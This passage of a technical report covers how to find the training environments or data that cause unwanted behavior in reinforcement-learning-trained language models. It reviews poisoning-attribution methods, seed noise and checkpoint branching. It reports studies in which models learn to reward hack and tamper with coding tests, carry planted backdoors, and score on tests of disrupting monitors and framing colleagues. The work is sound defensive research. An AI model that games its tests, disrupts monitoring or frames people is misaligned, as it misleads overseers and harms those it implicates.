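| CIFAR-10, red square | 49,970 | 20 | scratch | 8 | 2,500 | 95.3% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR-10, red square | 50,000 | 50 | scratch | 16 | 12,490 | 96.9% | 54.4% |
| Handwritten digits, by user | 3,578 | 10 | scratch | 16 | 1,890 | 100% | 78.9% |
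| ImageNet, by web address | 5,025 | 5 | warm | 12 | 740 | 100% | 78.0% |
| Book reviews, by user | 1,000 | 11 | warm | 24 | 2,630 | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10, red square | 50,000 | 50 | warm | 24 | 18,730 | 97.5% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-10, red square | 49,970 | 20 | warm | 48 | 14,980 | 99.0% | 64.8% |

The experiment in the first row retrained only the last layer of an existing model. The ImageNet search, the closest in size to the running example, took about 740 models to search 5,025 sources, far fewer than one per source. The review search took about 2,630 models for 1,000 sources. Leaving out each source once would have taken only about 1,000 models, but with 11 poisoned sources it could easily have found nothing.

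In the running example, k log₂ N is 35.9, so a search takes about 290 runs if the constant c is 8, about 860 if it is 24, and about 1,720 if it is 48, the largest value in the table. The formula is therefore of little use for predicting how many runs a search needs until someone measures c in an experiment with similar environments.

The invented rates roughly indicate which end of the range applies. With seed noise of 4 points and shares of 20% to 80%, the standard error of one environment's estimated effect is about 0.7 points after 290 runs and 0.4 after 860. After 290 runs, a culprit with an average effect of 2.4 points would be about 3.5 standard errors above zero. The highest estimate among 4,000 harmless environments would typically be about the same, so the search would be unreliable. After 860 runs, the culprit would be 6 standard errors above zero and easy to distinguish. The one-round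 design that compares whole sets needed only about 160 runs when it used the rates themselves, but it had the best pool size for three culprits and a correct model of how they combine.

A single missed culprit can preserve the behavior, so a recall of 78% may not be enough. If a search found each of the three culprits with a probability of 78%, independently of the others, it would find all three only 47% of the time, which makes the check after removal essential.

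Recall also depends heavily on the share of items kept in each run. When Lin and colleagues kept half of the items in every run, recall on the handwritten digits fell from 78.9% to 7.8% with the same number of models. A random half almost always contains several of the ten poisoned users, so the wrong label hardly varies between runs. With 20 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, the best share depended on the test image. Keeping 40% worked better than keeping 60% on average, but worse for some test images.

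### Starting from the trained model

Lin and colleagues took 108.5 seconds to train each subset model from scratch on CIFAR-10. Warm-starting, their term for training the finished model a little further on the subset, took 7.9 seconds, about one-fourteenth as long. They used only warm-starting on ImageNet and the reviews because training from scratch required too much compute.

A warm start instead tests whether a model that has already learned the false label forgets it when most of the poisoned items are missing. A few remaining items can be enough to maintain the label, so Lin and colleagues kept smaller shares, from 1% to 50%. They also set the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, high enough for most models to lose about 20% of their accuracy. At a lower rate, the false label might have persisted even in runs without any poisoned items.

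With 50 poisoned images and c = 16, the warm start raised recall from 54.4% to 77.6% at the same precision. But with 20 poisoned images and c = 8, it lowered recall from 58.8% to 0.8%. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to noise, and training six times as many models raised recall to 64.8%. If the training times above hold for both versions, those 14,980 warm runs still took less than half as long in total as the 2,500 runs from scratch.

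Comparing designs only by their number of runs can therefore be misleading, since the better design may use many more. The result also suggests that before branching from a late checkpoint in reinforcement learning, the searchers can plant a known behavior and check whether the model loses it once they remove the environment responsible.

### Sources nested in groups

Many datasets have a natural hierarchy. For example, a user writes several reviews, and many users join in the same period. Lin and colleagues use this hierarchy to choose each training subset, including each group with one probability and then each member of the chosen groups with another. They first run a regression on the groups to identify suspicious ones, then run a second regression on the same training runs to look for the individual members responsible.

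One experiment covered 307,159 reviewers, divided into 308 groups by the date of each reviewer's first review. Fifteen reviewers were deliberately poisoned, ten in one group and five in another. With 1,588 models, the nested search identified 60% of the poisoned reviewers with almost no false positives. A search without groups found none using the same number of models. Identifying the two groups took fewer runs than identifying the individuals, so a developer could stop early and still know which groups contained poisoned reviewers.

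The running example could use the same design with 40 groups of 100 environments, arranged by builder or by shared verifier code. The searchers would first learn which builders to suspect, then use the same runs to examine those builders' environments. As with any grouping, the gain depends on the poisoned environments being concentrated in a few groups, as the 15 poisoned reviewers were by design.

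### Overlapping groups in federated learning

In federated learning, several organizations called clients train one model together. Each client trains a copy on its own data and sends the result to a server, which combines the copies. Under secure aggregation, a privacy protocol, the server sees only the combined result, so it cannot inspect a suspicious client directly. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) uses group testing to find malicious clients under this restriction.

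Their main experiments have 15 clients in eight overlapping groups of four. The server combines the copies within each group and tests the eight resulting models on a small validation set. In one attack on CIFAR-10, malicious clients label horses as deer. The server flags a group if its model recognizes less than 96% as many horses as the best group's model. A decoder then compares how probable the eight verdicts t are if client i is honest and if it is malicious:

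L_i = log [ P(t | i honest) / P(t | i malicious) ].

It flags clients whose L_i falls below a threshold, and the server excludes them from the rest of training. The calculation assumes that each group's test result is wrong with probability 0.05, a value that Xhemrishi and colleagues chose arbitrarily. They report that the results are robust to other choices.

With five malicious clients and no defense, the final model misclassified nearly 40% of horses as deer. Group testing reduced this to 7%, compared with 19% for a rival method that limits the influence of unusual clients without identifying them.

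Eight yes-or-no verdicts cannot reliably identify five malicious clients out of 15, because there are 3,003 possible sets of five and only 256 possible lists of verdicts. By the counting bound, the server can name the exact set at most 8.5% of the time if all sets are equally likely. The defense still worked, which supports the earlier point that a developer may not need to identify every culprit. On photographs of skin lesions, it did better than removing all the malicious clients and no others, apparently because it also excluded honest clients with unbalanced data.

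The experiments made the server's task considerably easier by giving it the label under attack and giving the decoder the true share of malicious clients, although further tests with a wrong share also gave good results. The validation set had only 100 images in ten classes, about ten of them horses. One more misclassified horse than in the best group was enough to flag a group, so the method probably worked only because the attack had a large effect.

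A journal version by Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2025) addresses part of this. It offers two decoding rules for cases where the number of malicious clients is unknown to the server. One relies on an estimate of that number. The other misses fewer malicious clients but wrongly flags more honest ones.

These tests take little computation because the clients have already trained their copies of the model. The server only has to combine those copies in different ways, and in the 2023 experiments it did so just once. Searching over environments normally requires training a new model for each group. Training briefly on each environment separately and combining the resulting models might imitate the federated design, but these experiments do not show whether a behavior learned in reinforcement learning would survive such a combination.

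### Clustering and unlearning

When any one poisoned item can cause the bad behavior on its own, leaving out a random group rarely removes the behavior, because other poisoned items usually remain. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by grouping training examples that have similar effects on the model, so the poisoned ones tend to end up together.

The search starts from one input that the model has misclassified because of the attack. For every training example, Shan and colleagues compute the gradient that would move the model's parameters toward giving all labels equal probability on that example. They use these gradients to divide the examples into two clusters. Then they test each cluster by unlearning it, which means training the finished model a little further so that it gives all labels equal probability on that cluster but keeps its answers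 on the rest. If the model is still at least as confident as before in the wrong label for the misclassified input, they set the cluster aside as clean. They divide the remaining examples and repeat the test until they can rule out no more clusters.

In one backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, the loss for the attacker's label was 0.09 before unlearning, which corresponds to a probability of about 91%. The loss fell to 0.02 (about 98%) after unlearning an innocent cluster and rose to 6.91 (about 0.1%) after unlearning a poisoned one. With a difference this large, a single test is usually enough.

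Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, including images and malware, precision was at least 98.4% and recall at least 96.8%. The search needed about three rounds of clustering for simple backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 and about eleven for a subtler attack. The whole search took between two minutes and three and a half hours on one GPU. Shan and colleagues also tried disguising the poisoned examples as harmless ones. This lowered precision and recall by only a few points, and usually made the attack fail before the search failed.

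The poisoned examples the search missed seem to have had little effect on the attack. When the trigger was eyeglasses, removing the missed examples lowered the attack's success rate by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for removing an equal number of randomly chosen poisoned examples. Recall can therefore understate a search's performance when some poisoned items are nearly harmless.

The three backdoor attacks on images poisoned 10% of the training data by default, compared with 0.1% or less in Lin and colleagues' experiments. The method also depends on gradients separating poisoned examples from clean ones. That is far from certain in reinforcement learning, where gradient methods had mixed results in Nautiyal's tests. Finally, unlearning only approximates retraining, because showing that a finished model can lose the behavior doesn't establish whether the behavior would have developed without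 the data.

### From classifiers to reinforcement learning

Lin and colleagues searched 3,578 users for ten culprits and 5,025 sources for five, so searching 4,000 environments for three is a problem of similar size. Their regression, their knockoffs, their nested groups and the way they choose subsets all treat training as a black box that takes a set of items and returns one number. That number can be a behavior rate, which is averaged over many prompts and so has less evaluation noise than the confidence on one test image, although it still varies between seeds.

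The 2,500 CIFAR-10 models trained from scratch took 108.5 seconds each, or about 75 hours in total. None of these experiments used a large language model, and a reinforcement-learning run over hundreds of environments takes far more computing than training one of these models. Lin and colleagues could try several values of c and several lists of shares, whereas a developer would probably have to choose both in advance.

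Classifiers also learn from fixed data, so a poisoned photograph is identical in every run that includes it. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own rollouts. Removing one environment changes how the model acts in the others, and it may never find an exploit that it found in an earlier run. Random subsets average over these differences, but individual runs will probably vary more than with classifiers, and a larger c may be necessary.

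Planted poison is also easier to find than many accidental flaws, because attackers designed it to produce one specific error that few or no other items could cause. Lin and colleagues also applied their method to 39 ordinary test images whose labels were unrelated to the planted poison. For four of them, the regression had not found a solution after an hour, possibly because no short list of training images was responsible. For the rest, removing the training images it selected lowered the model's confidence more than removing random ones did, but often did not change the label. A habit such as test tampering could have a few strong causes, like the planted error, or many weak ones, like an ordinary label.

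The same trained models can help find the source of several behaviors, because the subsets don't depend on the behavior under investigation. Lin and colleagues planted three triggers at once, with 20 images each, and used one set of models to search for all of them. Precision was above 96% for each trigger and recall was between 65% and 90%. A developer who had trained several hundred models on random subsets of environments could likewise keep them and evaluate them for unwanted behaviors discovered later, without further training.

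## Repeated training runs

The invented example assumed that runs differing only in their seed have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points in behavior rate. Older work on deep reinforcement learning, which trained small networks to control simulated robots or play video games, suggests that the spread can be large. In 2017, Henderson and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times with identical settings, and the averages of two groups of five runs looked like the results of two different algorithms. Agarwal and colleagues warned in 2021 that comparisons based on a few runs each were unreliable. In language models, benchmark scores vary much less between runs than this older work suggests, but some unwanted behaviors vary a great deal.

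### Benchmark scores

*WinDOM* (2026) describes three GRPO runs that trained a small model to locate items on a computer screen. The seed determined which 8,000 prompts each run used, their order, and the random choices within each rollout. All three runs started from the same checkpoint, and the model always gave its most probable answer in evaluation, so any difference between them came from training. Their accuracy differed by at most 0.9 points on one test and by 0.6 and 0.4 on two others. In a search for poisoned environments, the training set is fixed, so the seed would affect only the order of the prompts and the rollouts.

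Other groups have repeated training runs on mathematics and programming. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) and *QLPO* (2026) each compare a new training method with GRPO on several benchmarks. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve competitive programming problems.

| Source | Model size (parameters) | Seeds | Score | Standard deviation between seeds |
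|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | 1.5 billion | 3 | six mathematics benchmarks | 0.46 points |
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | 7 billion | 3 | six mathematics benchmarks | 0.44 points |
| *QLPO* | 3 billion | 3 | five benchmarks | 0.7 points |
| *QLPO* | 7 billion | 3 | five benchmarks | 0.5 points |
| Zheng and colleagues | 7 billion | 3 | programming problems | 0.7 to 1.0 points |
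| Zheng and colleagues | 32 billion | 3 | programming problems | 0.5 points or less |

With three runs, the 95% interval for a standard deviation extends from about half the estimate to six times it, so the agreement between separate experiments is stronger evidence than any one experiment.

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) repeated a much longer run, training an 8-billion-parameter model three times for 16,000 GPU-hours each. They fitted a curve to its pass rate on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems. The curve levels off at about 61%, and this estimated ceiling varied by at most 1.5 points in either direction. They adopted a margin of 2 points for comparing runs. When they then undid the design choices in their training method one at a time, the ceilings all stayed within about that margin. Small effects on the ceiling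 could therefore have gone unnoticed, just as the effect of removing one weak culprit could.

Using the same seeds on both sides of a comparison may reduce the noise. *The Illusion of Diversity* used the same three seeds for GRPO and for its own method. At 1.5 billion parameters, the new method led by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points on the three seeds, a standard deviation of 0.17. If the two sets of runs had been independent, the spread within each set would imply a standard deviation of 0.76. At 7 billion parameters, the corresponding standard deviations are 0.26 and 0.59. Searchers could also give a leave-out run and its control the same seed. The noise may fall less in that case, because removing environments changes which tasks the model trains on and in what order, so the two runs may soon have little in common.

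### Noise from the evaluation

Larger figures for seed noise sometimes measure evaluation noise instead of differences between training runs. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) evaluated nine finished models 20 times each without retraining them, changing only the seed that controls how a model samples its answers. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the most noise on two mathematics tests that have only 30 and 40 questions. The upper figure may be a range instead of a standard deviation, because a score based on independent answers to 30 questions cannot have a standard deviation above about 9 points.

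Averaging ten evaluations made the scores much steadier, but differences caused by hardware are harder to average away. When Hochlehnert and colleagues evaluated the same models on five computing clusters, scores on the 30-question test differed by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. If the searchers evaluated their control runs on one cluster and their leave-out runs on another, they could mistake such a difference for the effect of a poisoned environment.

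### Unwanted behaviors

A benchmark score measures roughly what the training rewards. An unwanted behavior may be a by-product, so two runs can earn the same reward with different amounts of it. Response length illustrates how a by-product can vary more than the score. In the 7-billion-parameter GRPO runs in *QLPO*, accuracy was 68.7% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, while the average response was 9,256 tokens long with a standard deviation of 1,076. Relative to its average, length varied about sixteen times as much as accuracy.

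Some behaviors hardly vary between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model three times to reason in Greek. Changing the seed made more difference than any change to the data or the training recipe, yet all three models reasoned entirely in Greek and at similar length. Fine-tuning may not vary in the same way as reinforcement learning, but this result is a reason not to assume that one behavior varies as much as another.

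Zheng and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect of a faulty verifier over several seeds. A strict verifier ran every test on the model's program, while a loose one ran only the tests with small inputs, so slow programs could pass. On hard problems, 17.3% of the programs exceeded the time or memory limit after training with the loose verifier, versus 8.7% with the strict one. The standard deviations over three seeds were 1.3 and 0.9 points for the 32-billion-parameter model. Some of this variation is evaluation noise, since ten answers to each of 123 problems can contribute up to about 1 point.

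The 8.6-point difference is large compared with the seed noise. With a threshold halfway between the two rates, a single run would give the wrong verdict less than once in 1,000 times. However, the verifier was loose for every task in the training set, whereas the aim of a search is to find a few poisoned environments among thousands.

Smaller differences are harder to rank from single runs. In one comparison of six verifiers, the four loosest led to 153, 167, 157 and 158 programs that exceeded the limits, listed from loosest to strictest. The loosest led to the fewest of the four, although it put the least pressure on the model to write efficient code.

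#### Misalignment after reward hacking

Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to reward hack in coding environments also behaved badly in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce this at the UK AI Security Institute with openly available models. They fine-tuned four models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing three ways to cheat on coding tests. After a short round of instruction training, they trained the models by reinforcement learning on programming problems where all three ways to cheat worked. They trained each model with two seeds.

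Both Olmo models learned to cheat on both seeds, and neither GPT-OSS model did on either. The Olmo models' degree of misalignment varied between seeds, and the table gives the rates for seed 1 and seed 2. In the middle row, the training prompt also described the tricks and told the model not to use them, a combination the team ran by mistake.

| Model and setting | Overall misalignment score | "Monitor Disruption" test | "Frame Colleague" test |
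|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, documents only | 12.8%, 10.0% | 4%, 10% | 65%, 39% |
| Olmo 7B, documents and prompt | 10.1%, 14.8% | 2%, 3% | 44%, 71% |
| Olmo 32B, documents only | 6.3%, 5.7% | 9%, 15% | 25%, 15% |

For the smaller model, the two seeds differ on the Frame Colleague test by 26 points in one comparison and 27 in the other. Together these gaps imply a standard deviation of about 19 points, almost five times the value in the invented example. The overall score, which averages several tests, varies less, with a standard deviation of about 2.7 points.

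These figures are rough, because two pairs of runs determine a standard deviation no better than three runs do. Evaluation noise probably doesn't explain the 26-point gap. If each rate comes from about 100 answers, as the whole-number percentages suggest, that gap is nearly four standard errors. The 10-point gap for the larger model is less than two standard errors and could be chance. Golechha and colleagues chose the checkpoints by hand, shortly after cheating peaked, so part of the difference may come from when they measured each run.

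The timing of the measurement also matters because, in several long runs, the reward collapsed to nearly zero and the model later learned to cheat again. A run that ended during the collapse would look clean even if its pool contained a poisoned environment. Evaluating several checkpoints from each run would catch many of these cases.

The controls used the same training with the tricks disabled. For Olmo 7B, the control also became slightly more misaligned, so the increase caused by cheating was less certain than the high misalignment rates suggest. Searchers who compared the poisoned runs only with the model before reinforcement learning would have overestimated that increase.

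A second replication trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 on a more varied set of flawed coding environments, without documents describing the exploits. Both models learned to cheat and also cheated in some new environments, but their scores on the misalignment tests stayed close to zero, except on one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before training too. The results are broken down by model rather than by seed, so they can't be used to estimate seed noise. Together, the two replications suggest that test tampering is easier to trace than a broader change in character, which may or may not follow from it.

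Few published experiments report the rate of an unwanted behavior for each seed. Nautiyal's experiment is another that does, but he used so few prompts that the differences between his three seeds could be evaluation noise alone.

### The error chance of a single run

These spreads can replace the invented one. If a culprit raises the behavior rate by d points and the threshold is again halfway between the two averages, the chance that a single run gets the wrong verdict is

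q = Φ(−d / 2σ),

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds, as before, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table applies this to effects of 2, 8 and 30 points. Where evaluation noise is part of a measured spread, it is part of σ here too.

| Measure the spread comes from | σ | Small effect, 2 points | Medium effect, 8 points | Large effect, 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics score, 7B | 0.5 | 2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
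| Programs over the limits, 32B | 1.3 | 22% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Overall misalignment, Olmo 7B | 2.7 | 36% | 7% | under 0.1% |
| Invented example | 4 | 40% | 16% | under 0.1% |
| Frame Colleague, Olmo 32B | 7 | 44% | 28% | 2% |
| Frame Colleague, Olmo 7B | 19 | 48% | 42% | 21% |

For a medium effect, the chance of error ranges from almost zero to almost 50%. The invented σ of 4 points is plausible because it falls between the measured extremes, but it could be far from the true value for any particular behavior. The noisy lower bound for finding three culprits with 8-point effects is about 50 runs if σ is 2.7 and about 1,600 if σ is 19.

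The uncertainty within each row is also large. The standard deviation of 1.3 points in the programming experiment comes from three seeds, so the true value could be as high as 8 points, which would raise the chance of error for an 8-point effect from 0.1% to about 31%. A developer therefore has to measure how much the behavior under investigation varies, using more than three control runs, before deciding how many runs to do.

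A small effect is hard to detect in almost every row. Even with a spread of 1.3 points, which is low for an unwanted behavior, more than a fifth of runs give the wrong verdict. Choosing a more sensitive evaluation may help more than adding runs. If prompts that make tampering tempting raise a culprit's effect from 2 points to 8 while the spread only doubles from 2.7 to 5.4, the chance of a wrong verdict falls from 36% to 23%.

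### What one run costs

Zheng and colleagues list the hardware and running time for each kind of training, and Khatri and colleagues give the GPU-hours for theirs. The newer GB200 chips do more work per hour than the H100s, so the figures are not directly comparable.

| Training | Model size (parameters) | GPUs | Hours per run | GPU-hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, reasoning | 7 billion | 32 H100 | 19 | about 600 |
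| Zheng and colleagues, coding in a terminal | 32 billion | 256 H100 | 16 | about 4,100 |
| Zheng and colleagues, reasoning with a code tool | 32 billion | 256 H100 | 18 | about 4,600 |
| Zheng and colleagues, reasoning | 32 billion | 256 H100 | 44 | about 11,300 |
| Khatri and colleagues, first comparisons | 8 billion | 80 GB200 | 44 to 50 | 3,500 to 4,000 |
| Khatri and colleagues, repeated runs | 8 billion | 80 GB200 | 200 | 16,000 |

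The first row may be too low, because another passage in the same paper lists 32 machines, not 32 GPUs, for this training. With eight GPUs per machine, a run would take about 4,900 GPU-hours.

Khatri and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model in one much longer run of 100,000 GPU-hours. They cite the same figure, on older H800 chips, for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was 3.75% of the compute used for that model's earlier training on text. They also report that the compute for reinforcement learning grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, so a current commercial run may use far more compute than any run in the table.

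Some runs also fail. Khatri and colleagues' initial recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when the training system was cutting off more than 10% of the model's answers for being too long. They needed a more stable recipe before they could compare longer runs. A search for poisoned environments would need one too, since a run that gives no clear result still costs money.

The compute that repeated runs require helps explain why most groups stop at three seeds. Khatri and colleagues' three repeated runs took 48,000 GPU-hours, about 12% of the roughly 400,000 in their whole study. Zheng and colleagues repeated their 32-billion-parameter reasoning runs with three seeds for each of three verifiers, which would take about 100,000 GPU-hours if all nine runs finished.

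A developer could first measure seed noise on a smaller model. Twenty runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, at 600 GPU-hours each, take about as much compute as one 32-billion-parameter reasoning run. The result might overstate the noise in the larger model. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, benchmark scores varied more at 7 billion parameters than at 32 billion, and Golechha and colleagues' smaller Olmo model had the larger gaps on the Frame Colleague test. Both comparisons used only two or three seeds per model, too few to estimate a correction factor, so the developer would still need some control runs at full size.

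## Branching from an earlier checkpoint and the cost of a full search

If the finished model tampers with tests and a checkpoint saved at 80% of training does not, the searchers can start each retraining run from that checkpoint and repeat only the last fifth of training, each time with a different set of environments. Each run then takes about a fifth of the compute of a full run, but the results can be misleading if the model had already learned part of the behavior before the checkpoint.

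### Making a branch

Suppose the original run on the 4,000 environments took 1,000 steps, and the developer saved a checkpoint every 50. To test one set of environments from step 800, the searchers:

1. Restore the model's weights from step 800, together with the optimizer state, the running averages of earlier gradients that help set the size of each update.
2. Restore the order in which the remaining tasks would have come.
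3. Remove the chosen environments and keep all the others exactly as they were in the original run.
4. Train to a fixed step, such as 1,000, which is the same for every branch.
5. Measure the behavior rate on the same prompts as for every other branch.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, followed a similar procedure with documents instead of environments. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI). They restored Ai2's checkpoint and optimizer state and gave the model the same text in the same order, but swapped in their own documents at 0.2% of the positions. Swapping kept both runs the same length, so Ai2's published run could serve as the control. Matching the order of the text made little difference. They needed 13 matched pairs of documents to detect the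 inserted collection with that control, and 14 with a control that Ai2 had trained on the same text in a different order.

A branch in reinforcement learning cannot have such an exact twin, because two branches soon produce different rollouts. The controls therefore need several seeds.

The environments may also have changed since the original run. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 147 environments. During the run they merged 305 fixes into 114 environment repositories and added some environments late. If someone has since repaired the poisoned environment, branches that use the current code will all look clean. The searchers need the versions that the original run used after step 800, including any changes made during that part of the run.

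Zarov and colleagues' training program also chose environments according to how fast the model was improving on them. Removing some environments from such a program changes how often it samples the others, and the size of the change differs from pool to pool. The searchers can avoid this by replaying the original run's sampling weights. They also need to apply the same rule in every branch to rollouts that were unfinished when the developer saved the checkpoint, such as discarding them.

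Researchers already use branches to compare training methods. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) compares two versions of a loss function by continuing training with each from the same step-900 checkpoint for about 150 steps. *LLM-ALSO* (2026), which concerns teams of agents, starts short branches with different reward settings from one checkpoint and always includes a branch that keeps the current setting. A new setting replaces the current one only if it does better than that unchanged branch.

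### Choosing the checkpoint

Finding a starting point takes no training, because the searchers only have to evaluate the saved checkpoints. With 1,000 prompts, a measured rate of 4% has a standard error of 0.6 points. In the running example, the rates might be:

| Step | 600 | 700 | 800 | 850 | 900 | 950 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior rate | 4% | 4% | 4% | 5% | 8% | 11% | 12% |

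Step 800 is the last checkpoint before the rise. Some developers may already have the measurements needed to find such a checkpoint. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4 was the first model family for which Anthropic ran an alignment assessment during training.

A gradual rise has no obvious starting point. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a verifier known biases and recorded when a model began to exploit them. They defined the start as the step where the extra reward from the bias and the share of high-scoring answers that exploited it had each passed a threshold, and they tried 12 pairs of thresholds. The starting step ranged only from 478 to 492 for a bias toward self-praise, but from 301 to 443 for a bias toward a particular format, which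 the model learned slowly. With a curve like the second, the searchers should branch before the earliest estimate, step 301.

The rate can also rise, fall and rise again. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, calls this a rebound, in which the model tries an exploit and fails, backs off, and later succeeds. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) attributes the second rise to a shortage of reward for honest solutions. In its experiments, one of two models never went back to hacking when the problems were easier, and both went back sooner when fewer correct solutions counted toward each update.

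A checkpoint from the quiet middle phase can look clean even though the model has already practiced the exploit, so the branch should start before the first rise. Evaluating every checkpoint is also safer than bisecting, which could find the second rise and miss the first. Removing environments that the model solves honestly might cause a rebound, so control branches with a random set of environments removed are useful here too.

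If the rate is already high when reinforcement learning begins, its main cause is earlier in training. Even a rate near zero does not rule out an earlier cause. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment from *Countdown-Code* (2026) in which models first learned from example solutions, 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of the six models then began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. In a case like this, removing environments may stop the behavior from growing, but the environments are only part of the cause.

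The evaluation prompts can also fail to elicit the behavior. In another *Countdown-Code* experiment, two models trained with prompts that described the loophole exploited it almost every time, but nearly stopped when the prompts no longer mentioned it. The searchers should therefore also evaluate the checkpoints on tasks from the training environments, where a learned exploit is most likely to appear.

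The end of the branch also needs to be chosen carefully, because the behavior starts at different steps in different runs. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) measured the first step at which at least half of a model's rollouts were hacks. Using the median of five runs to predict the median of five others with identical settings gave an average error of 24%. A branch that ends soon after the step where the behavior rose in the original run will therefore miss the behavior on some seeds.

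Training for longer does little harm once the rate has leveled off. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports almost the same hacking rates on its easier dataset after 800 steps as after 400. In the running example, the control branches would show whether step 1,000 is late enough.

### Behavior learned before the branch

The main risk is that the model has already learned the behavior by the branch point. Suppose the searchers branch at step 900, when the behavior's rate is 8%, and leave out all three culprits. If the model keeps what it has learned, the behavior persists, and the searchers wrongly conclude that they have not removed the cause. In keep-only tests, the behavior appears in every pool, so the searchers wrongly blame pools that contain no culprit.

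Earlier learning fades at widely varying rates. Banaei and colleagues measured how much more probable a document became after a model trained on it once. This effect fell to 68% of its peak after 1,000 to 2,000 further updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000 and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. But when they put the model and its control through the rest of Ai2's training recipe, including reinforcement learning, 89% of the remaining effect persisted.

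Learned behaviors vary as much as remembered text in how well they survive further training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that a backdoor planted in a model's first stage of training survived clean supervised training, preference training and reinforcement learning. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training removed a backdoor learned from supervised examples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that further training on simulated safety data reduced a backdoor's success rate to nearly zero in a 6.9-billion-parameter model. None of these experiments tested whether a habit learned in one environment fades while the model trains on others, so searchers have to check this on their own model.

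To check the branch point, the searchers train a branch with all suspects removed. At the start of the search all 4,000 environments are suspects, so this branch has to use trusted environments from outside the set, perhaps ones left over from an earlier model that never showed the behavior. If the average rate of the behavior over six seeds stays near 4%, the branch point is early enough. If it is near 12%, the searchers must go back to an earlier checkpoint. The rate at the checkpoint itself should also be near 4%. If it is higher, the trusted environments may have trained the behavior away, and other environments might not.

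A developer without trusted environments can learn something similar from the first few pools. When each pool is a random quarter of the environments, 42% of pools contain none of the three culprits. With the error chance of 0.16 from the invented example, the first ten pools would all test positive only 0.3% of the time. If they do, the model probably had the behavior before the branch, or there are many more than three culprits.

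A search from a good branch point can still miss some causes. One environment might introduce the model to an exploit before step 800, and another might make it a habit afterwards. Branches from step 800 can identify only the second. Deng and colleagues estimated how strongly rewarding a hack on one coding problem increased hacking on others, and the problems that spread hacking most were not simply those with the most frequent failures. Because branches can miss causes, a search that uses them should end with a full run from the beginning of training, without the environments it has identified.

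### How much training each environment gets

A smaller pool changes how much training comes from each environment. Suppose a branch keeps 1,000 of the 4,000 environments and the original run had 200 steps left. The searchers can choose among three rules.

| What stays the same | Steps | Training per environment | Cost, as a share of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 200 | four times the original | 20% |
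| Training per environment | 50 | same as the original | 5% |
| Both, with trusted environments filling the gaps | 200 | same as the original | 20% |

Keeping the number of steps fixed makes a culprit easier to detect, but it can also make a slightly faulty environment look like a culprit. The effect that Banaei and colleagues measured grew in proportion to the number of times the model saw a document, up to 32 exposures. In reinforcement learning, Deng and colleagues found that more rollouts per problem could make hacking start earlier. Training on an environment four times as much may still have less than four times the effect, because the model learns nothing more from a task it always solves.

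Keeping the amount of training per environment fixed takes the least compute, but 50 steps may be too few for the behavior to develop. *FlashREINFORCE* reports a late change in a different setting, a comparison of two training methods. One method reached 51.9 on a mathematics test and then collapsed by step 1,237, while the other was still stable after 2,160 steps. A comparison that stopped before the collapse would have missed the main difference between them.

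Filling the gaps with trusted environments avoids both problems. The added clean data need not hide the culprit, since *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs* found that the number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor stays nearly constant as the amount of clean data grows. Clean data can even help plant the backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on small sets of poisoned examples that failed to plant a backdoor alone but succeeded when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format, apparently because the contrast made clear which feature was the trigger. Testing small pools without such filler could therefore wrongly clear a culprit.

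Filler environments should resemble the suspects but not share their flaw. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that hacking increases as more prompts share a verifier error, so if many filler environments had the same faulty verifier, they could cause hacking themselves.

The learning rate also affects the dose. In Banaei and colleagues' run, it fell steadily to zero, and the peak effect of a document fell with it, from 0.084 near the start to 0.022 near the end. If the original reinforcement-learning run also lowered its learning rate, each environment has less influence in a late branch than it had earlier in the run. Raising the rate would strengthen the effect, but the branch would no longer reproduce the original run, so branching from an earlier checkpoint is safer.

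### Short branches and smaller models

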